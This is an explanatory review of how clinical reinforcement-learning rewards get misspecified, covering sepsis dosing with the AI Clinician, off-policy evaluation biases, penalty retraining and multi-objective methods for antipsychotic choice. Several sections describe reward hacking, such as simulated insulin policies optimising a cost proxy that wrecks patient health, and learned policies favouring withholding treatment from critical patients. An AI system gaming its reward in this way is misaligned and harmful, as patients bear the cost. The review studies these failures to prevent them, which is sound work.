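# Multiple objectives, constraints and clinician vetoes as remedies for badly specified rewards in clinical reinforcement learning

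## How a treatment goal becomes a reward, and how the reward goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical score, the reward, that follows its actions. It suits problems in which each decision changes the situation the next one must address. Much of medicine has this form. A doctor in intensive care, for example, adjusts a drug, watches how the patient responds and adjusts it again. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies from 2010 to 2019 that applied the method to intensive care. Seventeen came from the last three years of that period, and most concerned drug dosing.

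A reinforcement learning program learns to increase a number, called the reward, that its designers give it. In Go, the reward comes from the rules, because a game ends with a winner. Healthcare has no such natural signal, as Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue in *Reward the Reward Designer*, so designers have to invent the reward. They regard reward design as the bottleneck for clinical use. A reward is misspecified when it differs from what patients and clinicians want from treatment. A treatment rule can exploit that difference and still be mathematically optimal, because optimality is measured only against the reward as written.

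### One patient as a decision process

Suppose a 68-year-old woman arrives in intensive care with dangerously low blood pressure from sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Her doctors can raise her blood pressure with fluid through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Both can hurt her, because excess fluid collects in the lungs and a high dose of vasopressor can starve the gut or the fingers of blood. If the doctors review both doses every four hours for two days, they make 12 decisions.

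The state $s_t$ describes the patient at decision $t$ by her age, other illnesses, blood pressure and latest laboratory results. The action $a_t$ is the pair of doses. She then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which Liu and colleagues liken to a prognosis, and the system records a reward $r_t$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, for every patient state. It resembles a clinical protocol but can depend on far more detail about the individual.

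States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, together with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, make up a Markov decision process (MDP). The return is the sum of rewards over the patient's course, with later rewards discounted:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 100 twelve steps from now counts as about 89. The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

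"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, regardless of how the patient got there. On a ward, this assumes that the state taken from the chart includes everything in the patient's history that affects what happens next. Two patients may have the same blood pressure at noon while one is recovering and the other is getting worse, and a state that leaves out the trend cannot distinguish them.

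Designers of sepsis systems usually draw on two sources for the reward. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) describes short-term rewards based on scores of how ill the patient currently is, and long-term rewards based on outcomes such as survival. The short-term reward often uses the SOFA score, which rates organ failure in intensive care, with higher scores being worse.

### Learning and testing on old records

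A program learning Go can play millions of bad moves without harming anyone, but trying out doses on septic patients could kill them. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) explains that this is why most reinforcement learning in healthcare is offline, meaning that the program learns a policy from recorded treatment without trying new actions on patients. The AI Clinician, for instance, learned its fluid and vasopressor doses from intensive-care records.

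The same restriction applies to testing. No patient has been treated under the new policy, so researchers use off-policy evaluation to estimate how patients would have fared under it. The estimate comes from records of patients treated under another policy, in this case whatever the doctors did, written as $\pi_b$ in the formulas below. Two estimators are common.

Weighted importance sampling reweights the patients in the records. For each patient $i$ the analyst works out how much more likely the new policy $\pi$ was than the doctors to give exactly the treatments that the patient received, and then takes a weighted average of the returns:

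$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Patients whose care resembled the new policy get more weight. The plain version of the method divides by the number of patients. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead adds a little bias but greatly reduces variance.

The estimate can become unreliable because each patient's weight is a product over all their decisions. Suppose the new policy prescribes one pair of doses for each state, and the doctors chose that pair half of the time. The chance that a patient's care matches the policy at all 12 decisions is 1 in 4,096. Out of 10,000 patients, only two or three have a weight above zero, and the estimate depends entirely on them. If they all lived, the policy appears to save everybody. A low effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, is a useful warning sign.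 It is roughly the number of patients the estimate uses, and Zhao asks researchers to report it along with uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines.

Fitted Q evaluation does without these weights. It estimates a function $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and following the new policy from then on. The analyst starts with $Q_0 = 0$ everywhere and runs a series of regressions on the records. In each round the regression predicts, from the recorded state and treatment, the target

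$$y = r_t + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_{t+1})\, Q_k(s_{t+1}, a')$$

and the fitted function becomes $Q_{k+1}$. After one round $Q$ contains only the immediate reward. After twelve, a reward for survival at the end of the two days has worked its way back to the first decision. Averaging $Q$ over the patients' first states, with the new policy choosing the treatment, gives the estimated value.

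This method uses every recorded step, including steps from patients whose later care differed from the new policy, so the estimate is much steadier. But each regression target depends on the value of the treatment the new policy would give next. Where doctors rarely gave that treatment to similar patients, the regression guesses its value from other patients, and that guess goes into the next round's targets. The final estimate can look precise with almost no data behind it.

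Both estimators also err in the same direction when the chart omits the reason for a treatment. Suppose 200 patients have identical charts, but 100 of them are sicker in a way that doctors can see at the bedside and do not record. Half of the sicker group and a tenth of the others will die, whatever the dose. The doctors give the high dose to 80 of the sicker patients and 20 of the others, so 42 of the 100 patients on the high dose die, against 18 of the 100 on the low dose. Weighted importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation both estimate mortality under "always give the high dose" at 42%, but the true figure is 30% under either dose. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

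Estimators may agree because they share an assumption, so Zhao treats their agreement only as a diagnostic. Similarly, offline algorithms that deliberately stay close to the recorded treatments reduce guessing about rare doses but don't supply the reasons missing from the record.

The same caution applies to the headline figures in this literature. In a study described in a review by Liu and colleagues, Weng and colleagues used the records of 5,565 patients with sepsis to learn an hourly target range for blood glucose. They estimated that 90-day mortality would fall from 31% to 24.7% if physicians kept glucose within the recommended ranges. They simulated new patient courses from the transition frequencies in the records, averaged the learned values along each course, and converted the averages to a death rate using a curve that related value to mortality, but no physician followed the policy.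 If glucose was harder to control in patients who were sicker for reasons missing from their records, part of the estimated 6.3-point reduction is due to differences in how sick the patients were.

### Four kinds of misspecified reward

Perfect records would still leave the question of what to reward, and clinical rewards go wrong in four recognisable ways.

The simplest error is to omit a harm. Another study in the review, by Wang and colleagues, trained a system to propose a daily combination of medicines from 180 drug categories. The system earned +15 if the patient survived to hospital discharge, −15 if the patient died, and 0 at every other step. This reward did not penalize a drug reaction that ruined the kidneys of a patient who survived. The design also kept the recommendations close to what doctors had prescribed, so the system probably picked up some of the doctors' caution about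 side effects from those prescriptions, though not from the reward.

A poor proxy is a measurement that stands in for the goal but stops tracking it once a system is optimised for it. The standard example is length of stay. Patients who recover quickly go home early, so a short stay looks like a sign of good care, but a system rewarded for short stays can also earn that reward by discharging people before they are well. Zhao gives adherence as another example, since a programme that rewards patients for taking their tablets may never measure whether the tablets help.

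Sometimes a reward includes everything that matters but gives it the wrong weights. Insulin lowers blood glucose, which can be dangerously high or dangerously low, so a reward for insulin dosing has to weigh one danger against the other. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) illustrates this by varying a setting that relates insulin to the carbohydrate in a meal. When the setting is too small, the patient gets too much insulin and glucose often drops dangerously low. When it is too large, the low episodes disappear but high ones become more common. The best setting in between depends on how heavily the reward penalises low readings compared with high ones. Weaning patients from a ventilator involves a similar trade-off. Prasad and colleagues penalised each additional hour on the machine and rewarded weaning when the patient's vital signs were steady afterwards. Weaning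 too early and weaning too late are both associated with higher mortality, and an hourly penalty that is slightly too large shifts the policy from weaning too late to weaning too early.

Composite rewards of this sort need weights, and Zhao points out that the weights embed judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs. He recommends testing sensitivity to the weights as a main analysis. If a small change in the weights produces a qualitatively different policy, the study has found a problem with the reward specification and should not declare any policy the best.

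The remaining kind is an outcome too late or too rare to learn from. Weng and colleagues gave +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 otherwise, which is close to what most people would want. But three days of hourly glucose targets involve 72 decisions, and the algorithm has to work out which of them helped from a single number fixed nearly three months later. Rare outcomes are also hard to learn from, because if 1 patient in 200 dies, nearly every course of treatment in the records ends with the same reward. There may be no gap between this kind of reward and the treatment goal. The gap opens when designers, unable to learn from the real outcome, add a quicker measure such as an hourly severity score, which brings back the problem of the poor proxy.

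This classification differs a little from the one used in general research on misspecified rewards. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes misweighting, ontological misspecification (different quantities for the same concept) and misspecified scope, in which the proxy covers only part of the relevant time or place. Length of stay fits the scope category quite well, since it measures nothing after discharge. The paper classifies an omitted cost as ontological misspecification. For clinical purposes it seems better to keep omissions separate, because adding a missing harm to the reward is a different task from finding a better measure of something already in it.

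### A controlled demonstration with simulated diabetes

Hospital records rarely give a clear example of reward misspecification, because nobody knows the true reward and nobody runs the policy. In a simulator, researchers can define the true reward and run the policy. Pan and colleagues used a glucose-control task that extends a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The simulated patient eats meals and wears a glucose sensor with noisy readings. Every five minutes, the program receives the last four hours of glucose levels and insulin doses and sets the next insulin dose.

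In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used a standard measure of the patient's health risk as the true reward and a reward that prioritized the monetary cost of insulin as the proxy. They started from a base policy that imitated a conventional feedback controller for insulin pumps. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated under this policy, so the proxy would have passed a sanity check. They then trained a policy on the proxy alone.

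| Policy | True return, in thousands (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy | −599.0 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |
| Trained on the proxy, with the best penalty for leaving the base policy | −47.6 |

These are medians over five training runs. Optimisation moved the policy into situations with a high proxy reward and a low true reward, and the total health-risk penalty grew more than eightfold from that of the controller training started with. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when a policy optimised for a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy ends up with a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a stricter test, calling a reward misspecified whenever its best policy earns a lower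 true return than the best policy for the true reward. By that standard, a treatment policy can improve on current practice and still come from a misspecified reward.

The last row of the table comes from a different kind of repair. The proxy stays as it is, and the training objective subtracts a penalty for straying:

$$J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}$$

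Here $J(\pi, \tilde{R})$ is the expected return on the proxy, $\mu$ measures how often a policy produces each combination of state and action, $\chi^2$ is a distance between two such distributions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised differences in doses alone, rather than in combinations of state and action, the best result was −73.4, no better than the base policy. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the controller at each step, and over hours these small reductions can push glucose far outside the healthy range. Giving doses close to those of accepted practice is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe.

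The figure of −47.6 somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the true reward. A hospital that could do that would not need a proxy. The same penalty gave −164.0 at the weakest setting they tried and −113.3 at the strongest, both worse than doing nothing. There is also a limit that no penalty setting removes. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train against the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They find that this reward could be arbitrarily low in situations the base policy never reaches. Hospital records have the same gap wherever doctors never gave a particular dose.

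The earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues used the same simulator, with the proxy and true reward nearly reversed. The proxy measured glycaemic risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of insulin and emergency visits to a patient with little money. (A summary table in the paper lists the objective as minimising health risk, which seems inconsistent with the text.) Larger networks trained on the proxy further reduced the risk of dangerously low glucose, but they gave more insulin, and the total cost of treatment rose. The paper prices an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so a visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks must therefore have used more than that many extra units for each visit they prevented. The true reward got worse without the sudden change in behaviour that the same study found in some of its traffic and pandemic tasks.

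The two experiments make a stronger argument together than either does alone, because optimising for cost ruined the patient's health and optimising for health ran up a bill that some patients could not pay. Cost is the proxy for some people and the goal for others, and a simulator cannot settle which it should be. Neither experiment involved real patients, and the designers chose these proxies to study failure, so the results don't show how often clinical rewards fail this badly. They do show that a positive correlation between the proxy and the goal under current practice gives little protection once an algorithm starts to optimise the proxy.

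### Three policies and one missing harm

To compare remedies, we can use an invented example in which a hospital can choose among three sepsis policies and knows their effects exactly, which no real hospital does. "Serious harm" means lasting damage from the treatment.

| Policy | Probability of survival | Probability of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.19 |

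An algorithm that maximises survival alone picks B. For every hundred patients, policy B saves four more than A but seriously harms twenty more. Some patients would accept that trade-off and others would not, but the algorithm does not account for it because the reward does not include harm. Policy C falls between the two, with one more survivor than A and nine more patients harmed.

Designers can treat survival and harm as separate objectives, so that the trade-off between them stays visible and open to choice. They can maximise survival under constraints, with a limit on expected harm or a ban on certain doses, although Laidlaw and colleagues object that this only moves the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the constraints. When the outcome comes too late to learn from, they can add intermediate rewards in a form that doesn't change which policy is best. They can also let a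 clinician refuse or replace a recommendation before it reaches the patient.

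## The AI Clinician for sepsis, retrained with penalties for dangerous doses

The most direct way to fix a reward that omits a harm is to subtract points whenever the harm occurs. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried this on the AI Clinician, whose original reward counted only survival. Their study tests the idea well because they published the size of the penalty and counted the dangerous recommendations before and after adding it.

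### How the AI Clinician chose its doses

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built the AI Clinician from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped similar steps into 750 states. Two further states represented death and discharge.

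The researchers divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, one for no drug and four for the quartiles of the doses doctors had given. The combinations of the two made 25 possible actions. The researchers then counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, left out transitions seen fewer than five times, and turned the counts into probabilities.

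The program used those probabilities to compute a policy by policy iteration. This method starts with a random policy, works out the value of every state under it, switches each state to the action with the highest value, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The result is a table with one recommended pair of doses for each of the 750 states. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Blood pressure and organ damage before that outcome did not affect the reward.

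The team built 500 versions of the model from different groupings of the data, kept the one with the highest lower bound on its estimated value, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The data from those hospitals didn't include 90-day outcomes, so the team used death in hospital instead. Weighted importance sampling gave the AI policy a median value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave and recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors.

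The estimate of 84.5 looks suspicious given the discounting. A patient who survives after a full 18 decisions earns $100 \times 0.99^{17}$, or 84.3 points, so the estimate is close to the highest possible value. It implies that almost everyone would have lived in a cohort where 16.4% died in hospital. Better dosing of two drugs is unlikely to achieve that. The estimate more probably depends on a small number of patients, nearly all survivors, whose care happened to match the policy.

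### Disputes over what it had learned

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the original paper's 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that when importance sampling evaluates the zero-drug policy, it discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest. They added that the AI policy could not be benefiting in the same way, because it gives more vasopressor than the doctors do.

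The reply explains the zero-drug score but doesn't rule out the same problem in the AI policy's score. The same estimator produced both numbers, and a policy can use plenty of vasopressor overall and still agree with the doctors mainly about patients who were going to live. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the extreme case, a policy that withholds all treatment from critical patients. It would score very well because doctors almost never do this, so the patients who died under treatment would get almost no weight.

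Other researchers saw a similar tendency in learned policies. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) reports that a standard algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment, which had almost never been tried on them, above treatments with known bad results. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) describes the same pattern.

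The AI Clinician had some protection against this because it could choose only actions that doctors had taken reasonably often. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommendation. In the other 237 states, 5% or fewer matched. Even 5% is a low threshold, because a doctor choosing at random among 25 actions would match 4% of the time.

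Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system. Their version left one patient without treatment for hours while mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries, was below the recommended 65 mmHg. This is weaker evidence than it looks because their model differed from the original. They used 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, 40% of whom died, and one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected to drawing conclusions from a single patient in this different model.

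The disagreement about the reward is harder to settle. Jeter and colleagues argued that a reward based only on survival kept the program from learning how vasopressors affect blood pressure, which is why doctors give them. Komorowski and colleagues answered that improving short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival, and that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets. Both points are sound, and the choice is again between a late outcome and a doubtful proxy. The four-hour steps also made the drugs' effect on blood pressure harder to learn. If a patient's pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one step, the record may show a patient with normal blood pressure who received the drug for no apparent reason.

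Komorowski and colleagues never presented the program as ready for patients. They called it a proof of concept and said it needed prospective testing.

### A first attempt with a related model

Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, looked for sudden large dose changes in a similar system that used a neural network in place of the 750 groups. Norepinephrine, the usual vasopressor, wears off within minutes, so such changes can make blood pressure crash or surge. The learned policy recommended jumping in one step between no vasopressor and the highest level for 756 of 2,160 test patients (35%), while doctors had made such a jump for 57 (2.6%).

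They added the change from the previous dose to the state, and a penalty for jumps to the training objective. The number of affected patients fell to 170, or 7.87%, which is still three times the doctors' figure. It isn't clear how much the penalty contributed. As written, it depends on which dose the network ranks first, and the small adjustments by which a network learns rarely change that ranking. The extra information in the state may have accounted for most of the improvement.

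Retraining with penalties for dangerous doses lowered the policy's estimated value from 10.9 to 8.07. The doctors' estimated value was 7.16, so the policy lost about three-quarters of its estimated advantage over them.

### Four hazardous scenarios

Festor and colleagues followed a safety-engineering method called Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems. Engineers and clinicians identify the hazards a system could create in its actual setting and turn them into requirements. They check the model against those requirements, revise it based on the findings and check it again. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), the review began with Jia's observation that no hard-coded rule stopped the AI Clinician from making an obviously dangerous decision.

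The clinicians on the team then defined four scenarios covering too little and too much of each drug. Two of the scenarios use central venous pressure, a rough measure of how full the circulation is, taken in a large vein near the heart.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Decision points with this condition | Doctors took the hazardous decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
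| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean arterial pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| D | Mean arterial pressure 75 or more, over 10 L of accumulated fluid, central venous pressure 15 or more | Over 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

The new reward kept the points for survival and death and subtracted 30 for each hazardous decision in the records:

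$$r_t = \pm 100 \ \text{(at the end only)} \; - \; 30 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{decision } t \text{ is hazardous}]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Festor and colleagues chose the value 30 by trial and error and describe it as necessary and sufficient to alter the policy. They then retrained the program with Q-learning, which updates the estimated value of each action from the recorded steps without a table of transition probabilities.

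### Fewer hazardous recommendations, but not many fewer

| | Hazardous decisions, out of 984,269 | Estimated value (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 (2.2%) | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 (2.0%) | 99.5 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 (1.9%) | 90 |

The doctors' row counts what they actually did. The other two rows count what each policy would have recommended in the same recorded situations, and no patient received those doses. (The doctors' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions may belong to two scenarios.)

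Festor and colleagues emphasise that the retrained policy made 12% fewer hazardous choices than the doctors. The original policy, which had no penalty, already made 1,410 fewer than the doctors, more than half of that difference. Adding the penalty removed another 1,150, or 5.7% of the original policy's hazardous choices.

Most of the retrained policy's remaining hazardous decisions must belong to scenario A. Doctors made at most 6,859 hazardous decisions across the other three scenarios, and the retrained policy did no worse than the doctors in any of them. It must therefore have recommended little or no treatment for a mean arterial pressure below 55 in at least 12,000 cases, more than 40% of the occasions when pressure was that low.

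The estimated values are weak evidence about whether the safety penalties reduced survival. Festor and colleagues point out that some fall was inevitable, because the retrained policy's score includes the penalties and the original policy's doesn't. Both policies would have to be scored on survival alone to show whether the penalties led to more deaths. The values are also implausible as estimates of survival. Without discounting, a value of 0 means that half of the patients die, and 99.5 means that one in 400 does. In the 2018 cohort, which came from the same database by the same selection process, 18.9% of patients had died by day 90, which corresponds to a value of about 62. There is therefore little evidence for the claim that the trade-off between performance and safety is "not really apparent here".

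### What a 30-point penalty can and cannot outweigh

If a patient survives with probability $p$ and nothing is discounted, the expected reward for survival is $100p - 100(1-p) = 200p - 100$. Each percentage point of survival is worth 2 points. Suppose a hazardous action leads to survival with probability $p_h$ and the best safe action with probability $p_s$, and later penalties are the same for both. The policy still chooses the hazardous action whenever

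$$200\,(p_h - p_s) > 30, \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad p_h - p_s > 0.15$$

So the penalty is worth 15 percentage points of survival. (With the 2018 discount factor it would be worth about 17 at the start of a typical course, because the reward for survival comes later and shrinks. An estimated value of 99.5 suggests that the 2022 study discounted little or not at all.)

A penalty equivalent to 15 percentage points of survival may not prevent hazardous choices, even though that would be an enormous effect for a real change in dose. The program compares estimates of survival, which inherit the bias in the records. Suppose that in some state 95% of untreated patients survived and only 70% of those given vasopressor did, because doctors treated the sicker ones. The program would then estimate survival to be 25 points higher without treatment, which is worth 50 points of reward. After the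 penalty, no treatment would still be 20 points ahead, so the policy would recommend this hazardous choice even if treatment actually improved survival.

Grouping the states probably weakens the penalty further. Blood pressure is only one of the variables used for clustering, so a patient with a pressure of 50 can share a group with otherwise similar patients at 65. The penalty applies to individual records, but the policy gives the whole group one recommendation. If a tenth of the untreated records in a group had a pressure below 55, the average penalty for not treating that group is 3 points, equal to 1.5 percentage points of survival. The best policy under this reward may then be to leave the group untreated, including the tenth for whom this is hazardous. Festor and colleagues changed the reward and the learning algorithm but describe no change to the groups, so the retrained policy probably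 kept this weakness. Jia and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since dose jumps became much rarer after they added the quantity that defined the hazard to the state.

A larger penalty would remove more of the hazardous choices but introduce new distortions. Penalties accumulate, so even at 30 points a patient who survives after seven hazardous decisions scores 100 − 210 = −110, which is lower than the score of a patient who died after none. The scenarios are also proxies, so a policy can avoid the penalties without making treatment safer. In scenario A, any dose of vasopressor avoids the penalty, even one too small to do much for a blood pressure of 50. The retrained policy did recommend more low-dose vasopressor. Festor and colleagues interpret this as possibly correcting untreated low blood pressure. They may be right, but a policy that gave just enough vasopressor to avoid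 the penalty would show the same pattern.

The three invented policies from the previous section show what a penalty does when all the estimates are correct. If each serious harm loses 30 points, policy A, with 80% survival and 10% harm, scores 60 − 3 = 57. Policy B, with 84% and 30%, scores 68 − 9 = 59, and policy C, with 81% and 19%, scores 62 − 5.7 = 56.3. B still scores highest, but A overtakes it once the penalty exceeds 40 points. C doesn't score highest at any penalty, although some patients might well prefer it. Whoever sets the penalty is choosing how much survival to give up for less harm, and a designer who adjusts the number until the policy changes makes that choice without stating it. Forbidding a dose outright avoids having to choose a penalty for it, but has its own difficulties.

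### Were the flagged decisions mistakes?

Doctors left a mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg essentially untreated more than half the time. Either intensive care in this hospital was very poor or the rule flags many reasonable decisions.

Festor and colleagues offer evidence for the second interpretation. They trained a model to predict which patients would receive a flagged decision. In scenario A, these patients tended to be less sick, with lower SOFA scores, low lactate (a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen) and no sedation. Their doctors may have chosen to tolerate a low reading because the patient was otherwise doing well. The authors concede that doctors probably made some flagged decisions deliberately. For example, doctors may raise blood pressure on purpose after some kinds of brain haemorrhage, which scenario B counts as an error. The authors also accept that some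 dying patients remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them, and that these patients would inflate the count of unsafe decisions and distort what the program learned.

The thresholds are uncertain too. Doctors have no agreed cut-off for low blood pressure, and the paper calls central venous pressure a poor proxy for fluid volume. The team therefore repeated the comparison between the doctors and the original policy over a range of blood pressure thresholds. The policy made fewer hazardous choices throughout, except in scenario C, where the difference was not statistically significant, so the comparison does not depend on the exact cut-off. However, this does not establish that the decisions counted as hazardous were wrong. A policy that agrees less often with doctors' deliberate exceptions will look safer on this measure even if it is not.

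Festor and colleagues respond to the criticism that the scenarios are arbitrary by saying that expert clinicians defined them and refined them over several rounds, within the limits of what the records contained. They add that the method is iterative, so later versions can include further hazards, such as giving fluid to patients with heart failure, and can adjust each penalty. This is a reasonable defence of scenario B, where a revised rule could exempt patients with a recorded brain haemorrhage. It works less well for scenario A, because the experts cannot write an exception based on a doctor's reason for tolerating a pressure of 50 if that reason was never recorded.

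## Antipsychotic drugs and blood tests: finding the best policy for every weighting

With a penalty, designers set the trade-off before they see the resulting policy. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the program instead keeps survival and harm as separate totals and finds the policies worth considering, and people then choose among them knowing the consequences. Medicine is a common example in this field, and *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (2021) mentions wanting an effective treatment with few side effects.

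### Three policies and two objectives

Suppose every decision earns a list of rewards $\mathbf{r}_t$, one for each objective. The vector return of a policy is the list of expected totals:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{r}_t \,\Big|\, s_1 = s\Big]$$

If harm counts as a negative reward, the three invented sepsis policies have the vector returns A = (0.80, −0.10), B = (0.84, −0.30) and C = (0.81, −0.19).

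One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A fourth policy with 79% survival and 20% harm would be worse than C on both objectives, and a hospital could discard it without asking anyone about their preferences. Among A, B and C, each gain in survival comes with more harm, so none dominates another and all three are Pareto-optimal.

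The usual way to choose among such policies is a weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation. With a weight $w$ on harm, each policy scores

$$\text{survival} - w \times \text{harm}$$

A penalty is one such weight. The 40-point penalty at which A overtook B corresponds to $w = 0.2$, because survival and death were 200 points apart. At that weight A and B both score 0.78 and C scores 0.772. C beats A only if $w$ is below about 0.11, and it beats B only if $w$ is above about 0.27. No weight meets both conditions, so no penalty could put C first, even though neither A nor B dominates it. C lies just inside the straight line from A to B on a graph of survival against safety, and maximizing a weighted sum can only yield policies on the outer edge.

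If the hospital gave B to a random 45% of patients and A to the rest, 19% would suffer harm, the same as under C, and 81.8% would survive, slightly more than under C. A defender of weighted sums could therefore argue that this lottery is better than C, but a patient who asks for a middle course probably does not want to be randomly assigned to either the gentle policy or the aggressive one.

### A schizophrenia trial with three outcomes

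In *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) found the best policy for every possible weighting in a real clinical problem. They used part of the data from the Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness (CATIE), an 18-month trial of drugs for schizophrenia. These drugs reduce psychotic symptoms, but many cause weight gain.

Most patients in the trial started on olanzapine, risperidone, quetiapine, ziprasidone or perphenazine, chosen at random. At each monthly visit they could stop that drug and move to a second phase. If the first drug had not controlled their symptoms, they had a 50% chance of getting clozapine and otherwise received olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine at random. If they had stopped because of side effects, they received olanzapine, risperidone, quetiapine or ziprasidone at random.

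Patients were assigned to drugs at random. These data therefore largely avoid the bias that doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment introduce into hospital records, though the value of the learned policy is still an estimate.

Lizotte and colleagues used three rewards, all measured at the end of a patient's time in the study: symptom severity on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, body mass index (BMI), and a quality-of-life score covering relationships, work and daily activities. They converted each to a percentile of the values patients had at the start and reversed the first two so that higher was better. A symptom reward of 70 means that the patient finished with milder symptoms than about 70% of patients had at the start.

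### Computing the best drug for every weight

For each drug, Lizotte and colleagues' program finds the range of preferences that makes it the best choice. They call this "inverse preference elicitation", as it reverses the procedure of asking a patient for a weighting and then learning the best policy for it. They object to asking first because accurate preferences are slow and difficult to get, and because the patient would never find out whether a slightly different answer would have led to a different drug.

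With two objectives, a single number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 describes the preference:

$$r_t(\delta) = (1-\delta)\, r_t^{\text{symptoms}} + \delta\, r_t^{\text{BMI}}$$

The program begins with the last decision. For a given patient, each drug has one expected reward for symptoms and another for BMI. As $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, the drug's weighted value moves in a straight line from the first number to the second. The best drug at any $\delta$ is the one with the highest line. Lizotte and colleagues illustrate this with four made-up actions:

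| Action | Value at δ = 0 | Value at δ = 1 | Best when δ is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 and 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.43 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | never |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.75 and 1 |

The boundary between actions 1 and 2 is where their values are equal. Solving $0.8 - 0.6\delta = 0.5 + 0.1\delta$ gives $\delta \approx 0.43$. Plotted against $\delta$, the value of the best action is a series of straight segments with kinks at 0.43 and 0.75.

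For the first decision, the value of a drug is its immediate reward plus the value the patient can expect from the best choice later. The kinks are in different places for patients who reach the second phase in different conditions. But between two neighbouring kinks on the combined list, every patient's value is a straight line, so the average is too. The program calculates the average only at the kinks and joins the points. It then looks for the highest line again, which may add new kinks, and moves back to the previous decision if there is one.

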